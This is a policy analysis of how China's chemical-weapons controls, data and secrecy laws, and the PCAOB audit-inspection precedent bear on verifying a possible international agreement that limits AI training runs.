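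China's controlled-chemicals regulation divides the chemicals into four categories:

- chemicals that can serve as weapons
- precursors, from which a producer can make weapons
- the main raw materials for making weapons
- certain other organic chemicals, excluding explosives and pure hydrocarbons

Article 5 requires anyone who produces, trades or uses these chemicals to report data and purposes to the authorities and accept their inspections. Companies may make chemicals in the most dangerous category only for research, medicine or protection, with approval and in small, government-designated facilities. They need a special licence to produce chemicals in the second and third categories, and organic chemicals in the fourth that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

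A regulation on AI training could copy much of this structure. It would ban runs above the draft's upper threshold, require licenses for runs between the two thresholds, and require reports on any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Declarations would have a clear legal basis, and officials wouldn't need to pretend to be investigating a crime or looking for hackers.

The chemical system also has a dedicated administration. Seventeen government bodies coordinate policy through a joint meeting, and an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does the daily work, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Provinces have their own implementation bodies, as do cities and counties with a large chemical industry. Companies submit their data through an online system. The Ministry of Industry and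 Information Technology's detailed rules of 2018 name implementing the Convention as one of their purposes.

This administration matters more than the security services for routine compliance. A state security officer can take a chemical company's files, but China needed forms, training, local staff and officials who understand chemistry to produce an annual declaration covering more than a thousand factories. It would need the equivalent to comply routinely with an AI agreement.

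### What the inspection record shows

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) that China had received 710 on-site inspections by March 2025. More than a quarter of these had little to do with Chinese industry, though the total is often cited as a measure of China's openness to inspection. The OPCW also inspects the recovery and destruction of the large numbers of chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China in 1945.

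| Up to | All inspections | Industry | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 621 | 475 | 146 |
| End of 2024 | 701 | 508 | 193 |
| March 2025 | 710 | Not published | Not published |

The 2023 figures come from the Foreign Ministry's report, which describes all 146 other inspections as visits concerning Japanese weapons. The 2024 figures come from China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which counts 508 visits to civilian industrial facilities but does not explain the remaining 193. Most of those presumably also concerned Japanese weapons.

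Inspections of the Japanese weapons are weak evidence of whether China would open its AI companies to inspectors, because China wants inspectors at those sites. Their visits put pressure on Japan to finish a clean-up that has missed four deadlines. The 508 industrial inspections are much better evidence, since Chinese companies had to admit foreigners to their own plants and the government gained no similar advantage.

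China has also declared more industrial facilities than any other member, according to its State Council Information Office. China's 2023 declaration listed 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough for inspection, about 28% of the world total. The military has also taken part. In June 2019 OPCW staff made a technical visit to a small facility at the armed forces' Academy of Military Sciences.

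China has worked to accommodate these visits. In a position paper for the Convention's 2023 review conference, China (2023) listed exceptions it had made during the pandemic, including five temporary points of entry and admitting inspectors during public holidays. The government could relax its border rules for inspectors, but the visits depended on its willingness to do so.

China's Foreign Ministry says that every inspection has confirmed the country's compliance. But routine inspectors visit only the sites a state has declared, so they can't confirm that it has declared everything. The United States has at times doubted China's account of its past weapons programme, and factory inspections can't resolve those doubts.

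International inspectors also see only a small part of the industry. The 475 industrial inspections up to April 2023 took place over 26 years, or about 18 a year. At that rate, visiting each of the 1,390 sites once would take about 75 years. Inspectors return more often to the riskier plants, so many others may never be inspected. Making sure those plants comply is mostly the job of Chinese officials, and domestic powers make the largest difference there.

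Those officials have had trouble even finding the companies. In April 2019, 22 years after the Convention took effect, the Xinjiang Department of Industry and Information Technology (2019) told local authorities to find out which firms in their areas made or used controlled chemicals. It also told them to make companies prepare plans for international inspections and assign someone to file the data. It explained that Xinjiang's firms were mostly small, scattered and of uneven technical quality. The department may only have been updating an old list, but it evidently didn't trust the list to be complete.

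Honest companies also make mistakes. The OPCW's inspectors often find errors in member states' declarations, for example about a plant's production capacity or main activities. China's position paper says that companies commonly struggle to tell which organic chemicals they must declare. Chinese officials responded with a catalogue of about 9,000 of them, published in 2019. In February 2025 the industry ministry was still issuing trial standards for companies' reports, according to ChemRadar's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025).

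An AI agreement would have similar problems with definitions. A developer might not know whether to include the computation used to generate training data, or whether ten small experiments count as one run. Police powers don't help with reporting mistakes caused by this kind of misunderstanding.

The fines are low. Under Shanghai's penalty guidelines, a company that builds a plant for controlled chemicals without approval must stop work and dismantle it. If it complies, it pays no fine. If it doesn't, the fine is 10,000 to 30,000 yuan (at most about $4,400), and hiding or destroying evidence adds 5,000 yuan. The order to dismantle is probably the main deterrent, because a chemical plant is expensive and hard to hide. An order to delete an illegal model would deter less, because an employee could already have copied the model to another server.

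China has also used its position to argue for lighter inspections. In its 2023 position paper, it opposed additional burdens on industry and proposed fewer repeat visits to plants that use certain common chemicals. This is normal bargaining by the country with the most sites to inspect. Chinese negotiators would probably argue for lighter inspections of data centres too, and American negotiators might well agree.

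### Civil nuclear inspections

China's civil nuclear industry is a weaker precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects some Chinese facilities, and two Chinese bodies, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, handle much of the domestic work. Neither is independent of the Party or the government, but the industry has a good reputation for technical competence.

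However, China is one of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so it doesn't have to accept the inspections that other members must. It offers the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses a few to inspect. The companies that run China's nuclear power plants are also state-owned. Their record shows that Chinese regulators can be competent without being independent, but it is little evidence of how a private AI developer would behave if a limit threatened its business.

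### Local governments that protect companies

Provinces and cities do most of the enforcement in China, but the optimistic case that these powers would help it comply treats the state as a single actor. Local leaders' careers have long depended heavily on economic growth, and a successful AI company brings investment, tax revenue and prestige. Anhui province has iFlytek, a large speech-recognition and AI company, while Guizhou has built much of its growth strategy around data centres. Officials there would have good reason to warn a company before an inspection or to accept a doubtful declaration.

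Air pollution shows how this can happen even when the central government cares about the result. A national plan for 2013 to 2017 required large reductions in pollution, but local governments in Hebei and Shandong, two centres of heavy industry, under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their factories. This changed when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities.

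Central teams didn't end the cheating everywhere. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, people working for the city's environmental bureau tampered with six national air-quality monitors about a hundred times in the year to March 2018. The ministry in Beijing noticed strange readings, and a court convicted 16 people, including the bureau's former head. The case matters for any plan to put cameras or sensors in data centres, because the local regulators were the ones who sabotaged the equipment.

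The central government won in Linfen because it had its own measurements and could punish local officials. It can punish local officials over AI too, but it does not yet have its own measurements of what AI chips are computing. No system reports this to Beijing the way air monitors send in hourly readings. Central inspectors could use electricity data to choose which sites to visit, but they would need technical staff to tell a forbidden training run from a large amount of ordinary customer traffic.

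Local reluctance has affected chemical controls too. NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, whose information runs to about 2015, warned that local officials might not enforce export controls on powerful state-owned companies. It also found that the central authorities struggled with small and medium-sized firms and with gathering useful intelligence on possible violations. This is worrying for an AI agreement because officials had the legal power to question all these companies but often didn't know which ones to question.

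### Campaigns, split runs and smuggled chips

Chinese regulators often enforce rules in campaigns, with a few months of intense activity followed by a quieter period. In April 2025, for example, the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and by June it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Campaigns are good at removing apps that anyone can download, but poor at enforcing a limit on training, because a company can wait until the campaign ends and finish a forbidden run before the next one.

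A company could also divide a large run into pieces. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so dividing a run of that size into four or five pieces would keep each within the draft's upper limit, and dividing it into about 400 would keep each below the threshold for approval. Training separate models and merging them usually works less well than a single long run. It would be easier for one company to train a model almost to the limit, save it, and pass it to another company to continue.

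The rules could prevent this by counting all the computation that went into a model, including its earlier versions. Chinese officials would then be well placed to enforce the rules, because they could demand records from both companies, compare the dates and question the engineers who transferred the files. Neither company could easily refuse. This is probably the best example of a violation that compulsory powers would help stop.

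Smuggled chips are harder to deal with. US export controls forbid the sale of the most advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, but some companies have obtained them through intermediaries. The Chinese government has had little reason to expose these purchases, which mainly break American law. Under an agreement, a company that declared such chips would reveal to the US government that it had them and might help investigators identify the supplier, so many companies would rather hide them. Negotiators could reduce the problem by offering an amnesty for chips that companies declare by a certain date, though the US government would probably dislike this.

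### The critique of "A Narrow Path"

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on superintelligent AI. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for models above a certain size. Politically independent national regulators would enforce the rules and could shut down training runs or dissolve companies.

A 2025 critique of this plan, based on China's political economy, argues that regulators in a one-party state can't be independent, local governments will protect their companies, developers will find loopholes, and the national government may stop wanting to comply. It recommends designing a treaty around competence and verifiability instead of independence, and giving central authorities a larger role.

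A regulator that takes orders from the Party can be very strict when the Party wants it to be, so the objection about independence is weaker than it looks. The critique cites the cancelled stock-market listing of Ant Group in 2020 as an example of political pressure on regulators, but the episode also shows that Chinese regulators can stop one of the country's most powerful companies within days if the leadership supports them. Lack of independence becomes a serious problem when the leadership is undecided or cares more about catching up with American developers than about the agreement.

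The objection about local governments is much stronger. The air-pollution cases support it, and they also make the critique's remedy of central control plausible. The critique also suggests using the Party committees inside companies, citing research that links Party involvement to greater regulatory transparency in food safety. But that research found a correlation in a very different industry, and a committee made up of an AI developer's own engineers might be as keen as the managers to finish a forbidden model.

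The critique's best example on loopholes is Pinduoduo, an online retailer whose app exploited security flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. Outside security researchers exposed this, and Google suspended the app in March 2023. The critique blames weak internal oversight. The case also suggests that Chinese regulators can miss serious misconduct in an app installed on hundreds of millions of phones. Such an app is far easier to examine than a private training cluster.

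Some of the critique's other points about loopholes apply to every country. Developers are learning to build better models with less training, and to improve results by using more computation when a model answers questions. Both trends make a limit on training less effective, which is a reason to revise it regularly, but they don't show that China would be unusually bad at enforcing it.

The critique's last objection is that the national government itself may choose to break an agreement. China still depends on foreign chips for its most advanced models, and a violation could end its access to them. This threat will weaken as Chinese chipmakers improve, and the leadership may decide that the benefits of a secret project exceed the risks. The critique suggests offering China lasting benefits, such as access to advanced chips and a share of the gains from safe AI, and imposing sanctions if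 it breaks the agreement.

These incentives might work, but China's powers over companies wouldn't add anything to them. Central inspectors, police officers and Party committees can help the leadership discover what a company or city is hiding from it, but they can't enforce an agreement against the leadership because they answer to it. If the leadership ordered a secret training run, even an honest police officer who found it could report it only to superiors who also answer to the leadership.

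## Can Chinese law stop a company from answering foreign inspectors?

Chinese law lets the government stop a company from answering foreign inspectors. Several laws forbid companies in China from giving data or secrets to foreign authorities without official approval, and the penalties are heavier than those for refusing China's own police. In 2022 the government gave approval for American inspectors to examine Chinese accounting firms, but only after refusing for more than a decade and after the United States had threatened to ban many Chinese companies from its stock markets.

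| Law | What it forbids | Way around it | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body | Approval by the "competent" authorities | 5 million yuan and loss of the business licence |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Giving such a body personal information stored in China | Approval by the "competent" authorities | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
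| State Secrets Law, with the Criminal Law | Giving state secrets to foreigners without authority | Approval under the secrecy rules | Life in prison, or death in the gravest cases |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4 | Unlawfully giving foreigners material related to national security | Lawful disclosure isn't espionage | 15 days' detention, or prosecution |
| National Intelligence Law, Article 7 | Revealing secrets of intelligence work | None stated | 15 days' detention, or prosecution |

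### Article 36 and similar rules

Whether Article 36 of the Data Security Law applies depends on where the data is stored and who receives it, so it applies even if an inspector reads a file in Hangzhou and leaves without a copy. It may not apply to speech, because the law defines data as a record of information, and an engineer who explains a training run from memory isn't handing over a record. Few engineers would want to rely on that argument, though, since the secrecy laws also cover speech.

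The penalties for breaking Article 36 give a company a strong reason to refuse a foreign inspector if the ministry objects. A company that breaks the article gets a warning and may also be fined 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine is 1 million to 5 million yuan, the managers responsible are fined up to 500,000 yuan each, and officials can suspend the business or revoke its licence. A company that refuses to give the same data to the Chinese police is fined at most 500,000 yuan.

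Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law is almost identical but covers only personal information. Training logs often contain the names of customers or staff, so both laws could apply to them. A company could remove the names first, but then an inspector would not know whom to interview about a suspicious job.

Other statutes contain narrower rules. A 2018 law on judicial assistance covers evidence for foreign criminal cases. Since March 2020, Article 177 of the Securities Law has barred foreign securities regulators from investigating directly in China, and barred anyone from sending documents about securities business out of China without approval.

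France has had a blocking rule since 1968, and US law generally bars American internet providers from giving the contents of users' messages directly to a foreign government unless that government has an agreement with the United States.

### Would an international inspectorate count?

The Data Security Law doesn't define a "foreign judicial or law-enforcement body". The Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, covers the work of regulators as well as police, so a team from a US government department would almost certainly count.

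It is less clear whether the rule covers an international inspectorate. "Foreign" here most naturally means "belonging to another country", which would not describe an organisation that China had joined. The Securities Law supports this reading, because its provision against sending documents to anyone abroad shows that the legislature can write a broader restriction when it wants one. A ministry that wanted to block the inspectors could reply that most of them are foreign nationals and that their findings go to foreign governments, so exempting them would defeat the rule's purpose.

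Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggest that China's Data Security Law need not stop companies from answering foreign inspectors. The law took effect in September 2021, and China reports that its companies received 33 industrial inspections under the Convention between April 2023 and the end of 2024. Either officials think Article 36 of the law doesn't apply to the Convention's inspectorate, or they treat the Convention and China's rules under it as the approval that Article 36 requires.

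Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, so negotiators could avoid the question with an AI agreement that lists the records inspectors may see and a State Council regulation that approves their release in advance. Without advance approval, a company might have to ask permission for each file.

### Who could approve

Article 36 doesn't name the competent authorities. Requests from foreign courts usually go through the Ministry of Justice, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) handles those from foreign securities regulators. No published rule assigns requests about AI training to a particular agency. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the Ministry of State Security could each claim jurisdiction, and data about military computing would fall under the Central Military Commission.

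The company would also need a separate security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration if inspectors wanted to take copies of files out of China and the files contained what Chinese law calls "important data". Under rules from 2022, the regulator has 45 working days (nine weeks) to complete the assessment, and longer in complicated cases. A wait that long would make a short-notice challenge inspection pointless.

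The government could solve this by naming a single office and giving it a deadline. If it didn't, any ministry that disliked the agreement could stall an inspection without openly refusing it.

### State secrets and espionage

The secrecy laws apply to disclosures to any foreign organisation, so it makes no difference under them whether an inspectorate is a law-enforcement body.

A state secret is a matter that affects national security and interests and that officials have classified through a legal procedure. For a set time, only a limited group may know it. The State Secrets Law lists science and technology among the subjects it covers. Its 2024 revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which don't qualify as state secrets but could do some harm if leaked.

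A private developer's training logs aren't state secrets by default. They could become secret if the developer worked for the army, or if officials decided its methods were important enough to classify. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, illegally supplying state secrets or "intelligence" to foreigners normally carries five to ten years in prison. Less serious cases carry up to five years, and especially serious ones carry ten years to life.

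An employee can't always tell in advance what is secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for helping an American company buy a database on Chinese oil wells. Xue's supporters said that the database was commercially available and that officials had classified it only after the sale.

The revised Counter-Espionage Law made the boundaries even vaguer. The 2014 version covered stealing, buying or unlawfully supplying state secrets or intelligence. Since July 2023, the definition has also covered "other documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests", classified or not. Details of an advanced AI model could easily fit that description.

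An answer the government has approved wouldn't be unlawful, so it wouldn't be espionage. The difficulty is with answers that go beyond the approval. Suppose officials let an engineer explain the job numbers in a declared cluster, and the engineer mentions a second, undeclared cluster. Inspectors would value that remark more than anything in the logs, but it could put the engineer in prison. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors much the same immunity as diplomats, but none to the local staff who talk to them.

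Chinese officers have already acted against people who collect information about companies for foreigners. In March 2023 they raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does background checks on businesses, and detained five Chinese employees. That May, state television showed raids on Capvision, a consultancy that arranged conversations between clients and industry experts. Both cases came before the new definition took effect, so the security services could evidently act without it.

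The duty to keep intelligence work secret is different, because the text of the National Intelligence Law includes no procedure for approving disclosure. An engineer who helped state security officers install equipment in a data centre must not reveal any secrets learned that way. Leaking them can bring up to 15 days' detention or a criminal charge. The officers could presumably release the engineer from this duty, but approval from the Cyberspace Administration under Article 36 wouldn't. Inspectors might not know there was something the engineer couldn't discuss.

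### More than a decade of refusals

The closest precedent for lifting these rules comes from accounting. In 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Its inspectors read audit work papers, in which auditors record what they checked and what they found. Foreign auditors of these companies must also accept inspection, and the PCAOB has inspected firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

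China refused to allow inspections by the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). According to Akin Gump's *Navigating the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2022), a law firm's guide to the dispute, Chinese companies and their auditors withheld documents, citing laws on state secrets and national security, and the Chinese authorities supported them. The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, not a government agency, but this didn't help it gain access. An international AI inspectorate probably shouldn't rely much on its legal form either.

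American regulators first tried pressuring the auditors. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US stock markets and the PCAOB, demanded papers from Deloitte's Chinese firm about Longtop, a software company with false accounts. The firm replied that its staff could go to prison in China if it complied. In January 2014 an American administrative judge barred the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks from auditing US-listed companies for six months. The firms appealed, and a year later they settled for $500,000 each. Punishing them had limited effect because they weren't really free to decide whether to hand over the papers.

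In 2013, the PCAOB and its Chinese counterparts signed a memorandum on sharing documents for investigations, but it didn't cover regular inspections. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the PCAOB's later account of the talks, which describes two Chinese conditions. Chinese officials had to review the papers before the PCAOB saw them, and access could come only under a cooperative agreement. Other countries had similar legal requirements, yet the PCAOB had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. With China, it either couldn't conclude an agreement or couldn't get the Chinese side to carry it out. Blocking rules alone therefore don't explain China's long refusal to allow inspections.

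### The threat of delisting

The pressure increased in April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. In May the Senate passed a bill to expel companies from US exchanges if the PCAOB couldn't inspect their auditors. That August China reportedly offered a trial joint inspection of a state-owned company (Nicodemus 2020, Compliance Week). Congress passed the bill anyway, and it became law on 18 December 2020 as the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act.

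Under the act, the PCAOB would decide each year whether a foreign government's position prevented it from inspecting and investigating that country's audit firms "completely". If it did, the SEC would identify the companies that used those firms, and it would have to ban trading in the shares of any company it identified three years in a row. A company that returned to trading by hiring an acceptable auditor and then went back to an unacceptable one would face a five-year ban.

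The PCAOB could find obstruction without first attempting an inspection. Akin Gump explains that it could rely on its past experience with a government, and that it usually ruled on a whole jurisdiction at once. Neither a Chinese promise to keep talking nor access to a few favoured audit firms would therefore stop the countdown to a US trading ban.

On 16 December 2021, the PCAOB (2021) announced that Chinese authorities were preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 firms there had signed audit reports for 191 public companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion. The SEC began naming affected companies in March 2022 and had named more than 135 by May.

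Chinese officials began to make concessions that spring. In mid-March, after the share prices of US-listed Chinese companies had collapsed, the government announced that the two sides were making progress towards a plan. In April the CSRC published a draft rule that let foreign regulators conduct inspections through a "cross-border regulatory cooperation mechanism". The earlier version would have had Chinese regulators do the inspections themselves.

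The draft didn't relax the secrecy laws, and Akin Gump noted that Chinese regulators would still control what information went abroad. But the CSRC said it also wanted to reduce the "unnecessary entrance of state secrets and sensitive information into working papers". With fewer secrets in a file, China could more comfortably show foreigners the complete file.

### The terms of the 2022 protocol

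On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance. As the PCAOB (2022) described it that day, the agreement gave the Americans:

- sole discretion to choose the audit firms, the audits and the suspected violations they looked into, without consulting Chinese authorities
- complete work papers with nothing blacked out, and the right to keep the information they needed
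- direct access to everyone involved in an audit, for interviews and formal testimony

The PCAOB could also pass information to the SEC. For a few kinds of data, such as personal details, inspectors could read the material without taking a copy. The PCAOB already used this arrangement in some other countries.

The CSRC emphasised different parts of the same agreement, saying that the Americans would receive documents through Chinese regulators and interview auditors with the participation and assistance of the Chinese side. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an American inspector can choose the questions while a Chinese official sits in the room. An auditor might still answer more cautiously in front of that official.

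Four months later, in a statement reprinted by the financial-markets publisher Mondo Visione, a CSRC official presented the result as routine cooperation between regulators that fitted "the legal and regulatory requirements in both jurisdictions". China never repealed its blocking rules. The bodies with power to approve access approved it, and the Americans dealt with two named authorities instead of having to ask several ministries separately.

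### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

PCAOB chair Erica Williams called the protocol a first step and said the real test was whether it worked in practice. The PCAOB sent 32 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November 2022, according to Winston Taylor's *PCAOB Resets The Clock On Delisting For China-Based Companies* (2023). The team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual. It examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong.

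According to PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the team deliberately picked from the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. It began with five audits, then added one at each firm in which the firm had done only part of the work for another auditor. Inspectors demanded the eighth file because of something one of the firms disclosed on the first day of fieldwork.

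The inspectors read thousands of pages. Chinese authorities supplied every document the inspectors asked for, without redactions, and arranged every interview. The PCAOB also tested its right to keep information by setting two deadlines for sending documents, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end, and China met both. According to the South China Morning Post, China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

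The PCAOB also investigated suspected violations alongside its inspections. It opened three investigations in March 2022, and the CSRC started helping it obtain documents in April, four months before the protocol. The PCAOB gave the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August and finished taking their testimony on 11 November.

After the August signing, the PCAOB told the authorities and the firms which firms it would inspect so that they could prepare, according to the fact sheet. The PCAOB's chair said, less precisely, that neither had received advance notice. Fieldwork began in September, so the firms probably had a few weeks to prepare. That is reasonable notice for an audit inspection, but it would give someone a long time to hide a training run.

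On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, which removed the immediate threat to about 170 companies. The SEC's *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) confirmed that China had complied with the main terms, "at least in 2022". The decision meant only that the PCAOB could inspect Chinese audit firms, and the PCAOB (2022) warned against reading it as a "clean bill of health" for them.

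In inspection reports published in May 2023, the PCAOB identified serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC audits. It said this was typical of first inspections in a new country. The results are some evidence that inspectors saw real papers, since a firm that had cleaned up its files would presumably have left fewer problems to find. But the deficiencies embarrassed the accountants rather than the Chinese government, so officials had little reason to hide them.

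### Access from 2023 to 2026

The PCAOB sent inspectors back to Hong Kong in June 2023 to review the audits of about a dozen Chinese companies, more than in the first round, according to unnamed sources quoted by the Taipei Times (2023). The companies included Didi, which Chinese regulators had fined less than a year earlier. If the report is right, American inspectors were reading audit papers about a company whose data China had treated as a matter of national security.

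In November 2023 the PCAOB announced sanctions against three firms and four individuals, with fines totalling $7.9 million (Williams (2023), *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*). PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, where staff had shared answers to internal training tests, paid most of this. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, noted the same day that the PCAOB had again been able to do its work in China that year (Gensler (2023), *Statement on PCAOB Enforcement Actions Regarding China-based Firms*). In March 2024 the PCAOB also penalised three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm.

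Congress had meanwhile amended the act to require a trading ban after two consecutive years of obstruction instead of three. PCAOB's *All International Updates* records that on 23 December 2022 its chair welcomed the change, a week after the finding of complete access.

Some American officials doubt that the inspections reveal enough. In May 2025, 23 state financial officers wrote to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, that China had only "ostensibly" granted access (Utah State Treasurer's *Letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins from 23 State Officials* (2025)). They pointed out that China had also cracked down on firms that carry out background checks on Chinese companies. The criticism is fair, because an auditor's file is more useful to someone who can compare it with independent information, and the raids of 2023 made such information harder to get. But the officers were asking for Chinese companies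 to leave US exchanges, so they had a reason to present the inspections as inadequate.

In February 2026, Atkins of the SEC told a Senate committee that the PCAOB's new board members would examine suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). He wanted to know whether competent auditors following American rules had robust access to Chinese companies listed in the United States.

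The inspections were still going on in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the organisation. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the chairman of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026)). At least some inspections were now taking place on the mainland, instead of in Hong Kong as they had in 2022. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the Americans repeated that they would not lower their standards in China and that cooperation depended on continued complete access.

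The PCAOB must consider at least once a year whether to make a new finding of obstruction. No such finding was in effect in late 2025, according to its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, and its *All Updates and News Releases* page lists none between September and 19 November 2026. Access has therefore lasted about four years, through a trade war and a change of administration in Washington.

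### How far the precedent goes

Williams thought the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". The timing supports this, since years of negotiation and lawsuits had produced very little and the protocol came 20 months after the act. The threat was also well designed, because it was large, followed a fixed schedule and left American regulators little room to accept a vague compromise. China's government could end the threat at any time by giving an approval that its own laws already allowed.

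That is encouraging for an AI agreement, since it shows that officials can make Chinese secrecy laws compatible with foreign access in a few months if the leadership decides that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. But the same episode shows how long the leadership can wait when it sees no such benefit.

AI developers have more sensitive material than accountants do. Audit papers contain bank records, contracts and sales figures, and the CSRC could tell companies to keep secrets out of them. A developer can't do the same with the logs of its largest training run, because inspectors need to know how much computation the run used, and the government may want to hide that. Model weights and training methods are even more sensitive, as the 2026 talks about outlawing leaks of AI technology suggest.

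China could also limit which audits were open to inspection by withdrawing companies from US exchanges. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB may still have been able to inspect their older audits, but it would have no right to inspect future ones once the companies had fully left the US market. An AI agreement couldn't let China withdraw its most sensitive developers, because they would most need inspecting.

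The economic threat may be weakening. Wu (2026) reported in *Why do mainland Chinese firms refuse to give up on Wall Street* that fewer Chinese companies joined US exchanges in the first half of 2026 than in any comparable period, though a steady number still wanted to. Many of the largest companies also have listings in Hong Kong, so a ban would hurt them less than it would have in 2022. China has kept the access open anyway, perhaps because doing so takes little effort now that the procedures exist.

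The audit inspections are also one-sided, since Chinese inspectors do not review American auditors' files. An AI agreement would presumably let China inspect American data centres. This would give Chinese leaders a reason, absent from the audit dispute, to approve access, so they might agree under a weaker threat. The agreement would also require American companies to open their most sensitive sites, and the US government might want its own blocking rules.

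## Should rivals believe what inspectors are shown in China?

Rivals should trust what inspectors in China measure themselves more than what companies tell the inspectors. A company's staff may well be honest, but the government can order them to help it and to keep that help secret. Inspectors can't easily tell an honest company from one following such orders, so a report that finds no violations should reassure other countries only a little if it is based mainly on company records and interviews.

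### Why a company is a poor witness

A company is a useful witness when its interests differ from its government's. Suppose a ministry wanted to use the data centre in Hangzhou for a secret training run that broke an AI agreement. The cloud provider might refuse, because a violation could cut off its supply of foreign chips. Even if the provider agreed, some of its engineers might object, and one of them might tell the inspectors.

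China's laws let the government remove most of these obstacles. Officers could cite Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law to have engineers relabel the secret run as ordinary customer traffic, and Article 7 to keep them quiet. Officials could coach the staff before the inspectors arrived, sit in on the interviews, and question everyone afterwards. The provider's lawyer could object that Article 7 requires help only "in accordance with law", and that deceiving a treaty inspectorate isn't lawful. That is a good argument, but the provider couldn't take it to an independent court.

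Inspectors might find that the government's declaration, the provider's logs and the engineers' answers all agree. Three matching accounts are normally more convincing than one, but if a single ministry shaped all three, they are about as convincing as the declaration alone.

The laws make deception easier, but they don't give China a motive to deceive or show that it would cheat. A government that wanted to keep the agreement would use the same powers to stop its companies from breaking it.

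### Closed societies

American officials had the same worry during the Cold War, when they argued that closed societies could cheat on arms control with less risk of exposure. Congress, the courts, the newspapers or disgruntled employees could expose a secret American programme, while a secret Soviet programme faced much less of that risk.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest example. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States, where several American scientists found it plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, which helped foreign scientists show that the victims had inhaled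 the anthrax.

The pathologists' courage shows that people in closed societies do preserve evidence, but the truth took 13 years to come out, whereas a forbidden training run might take a few months. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that Russian law still makes it a crime to disclose information about the former Soviet programme, and that key military sites remain closed to outsiders.

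China's AI industry is much more open than Soviet military biology was. Its researchers publish papers, change jobs and release models anyone can download. But the travel approvals China introduced for AI staff in 2026 make it harder for foreigners to meet them, and a secret project would presumably use people who don't publish.

### American findings and Chinese replies

For years, the US government has questioned whether China complies with the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, but it does not accuse China of current violations.

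In its 2025 report, the State Department assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, several years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. China has filed a voluntary report with the Convention's other members every year since 1989. According to the State Department, none has disclosed the programme or identified the two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where China allegedly produced the weapons. The United States says it therefore cannot determine whether China ever eliminated the programme. It is also concerned about recent Chinese military research on marine toxins.

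The State Department's 2025 report is milder about China than its past statements. NTI's *China Biological Overview* quotes a 2005 State Department report that China maintained "some elements of an offensive BW capability in violation" of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2025, the department still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, but describes China's activities only as raising concerns.

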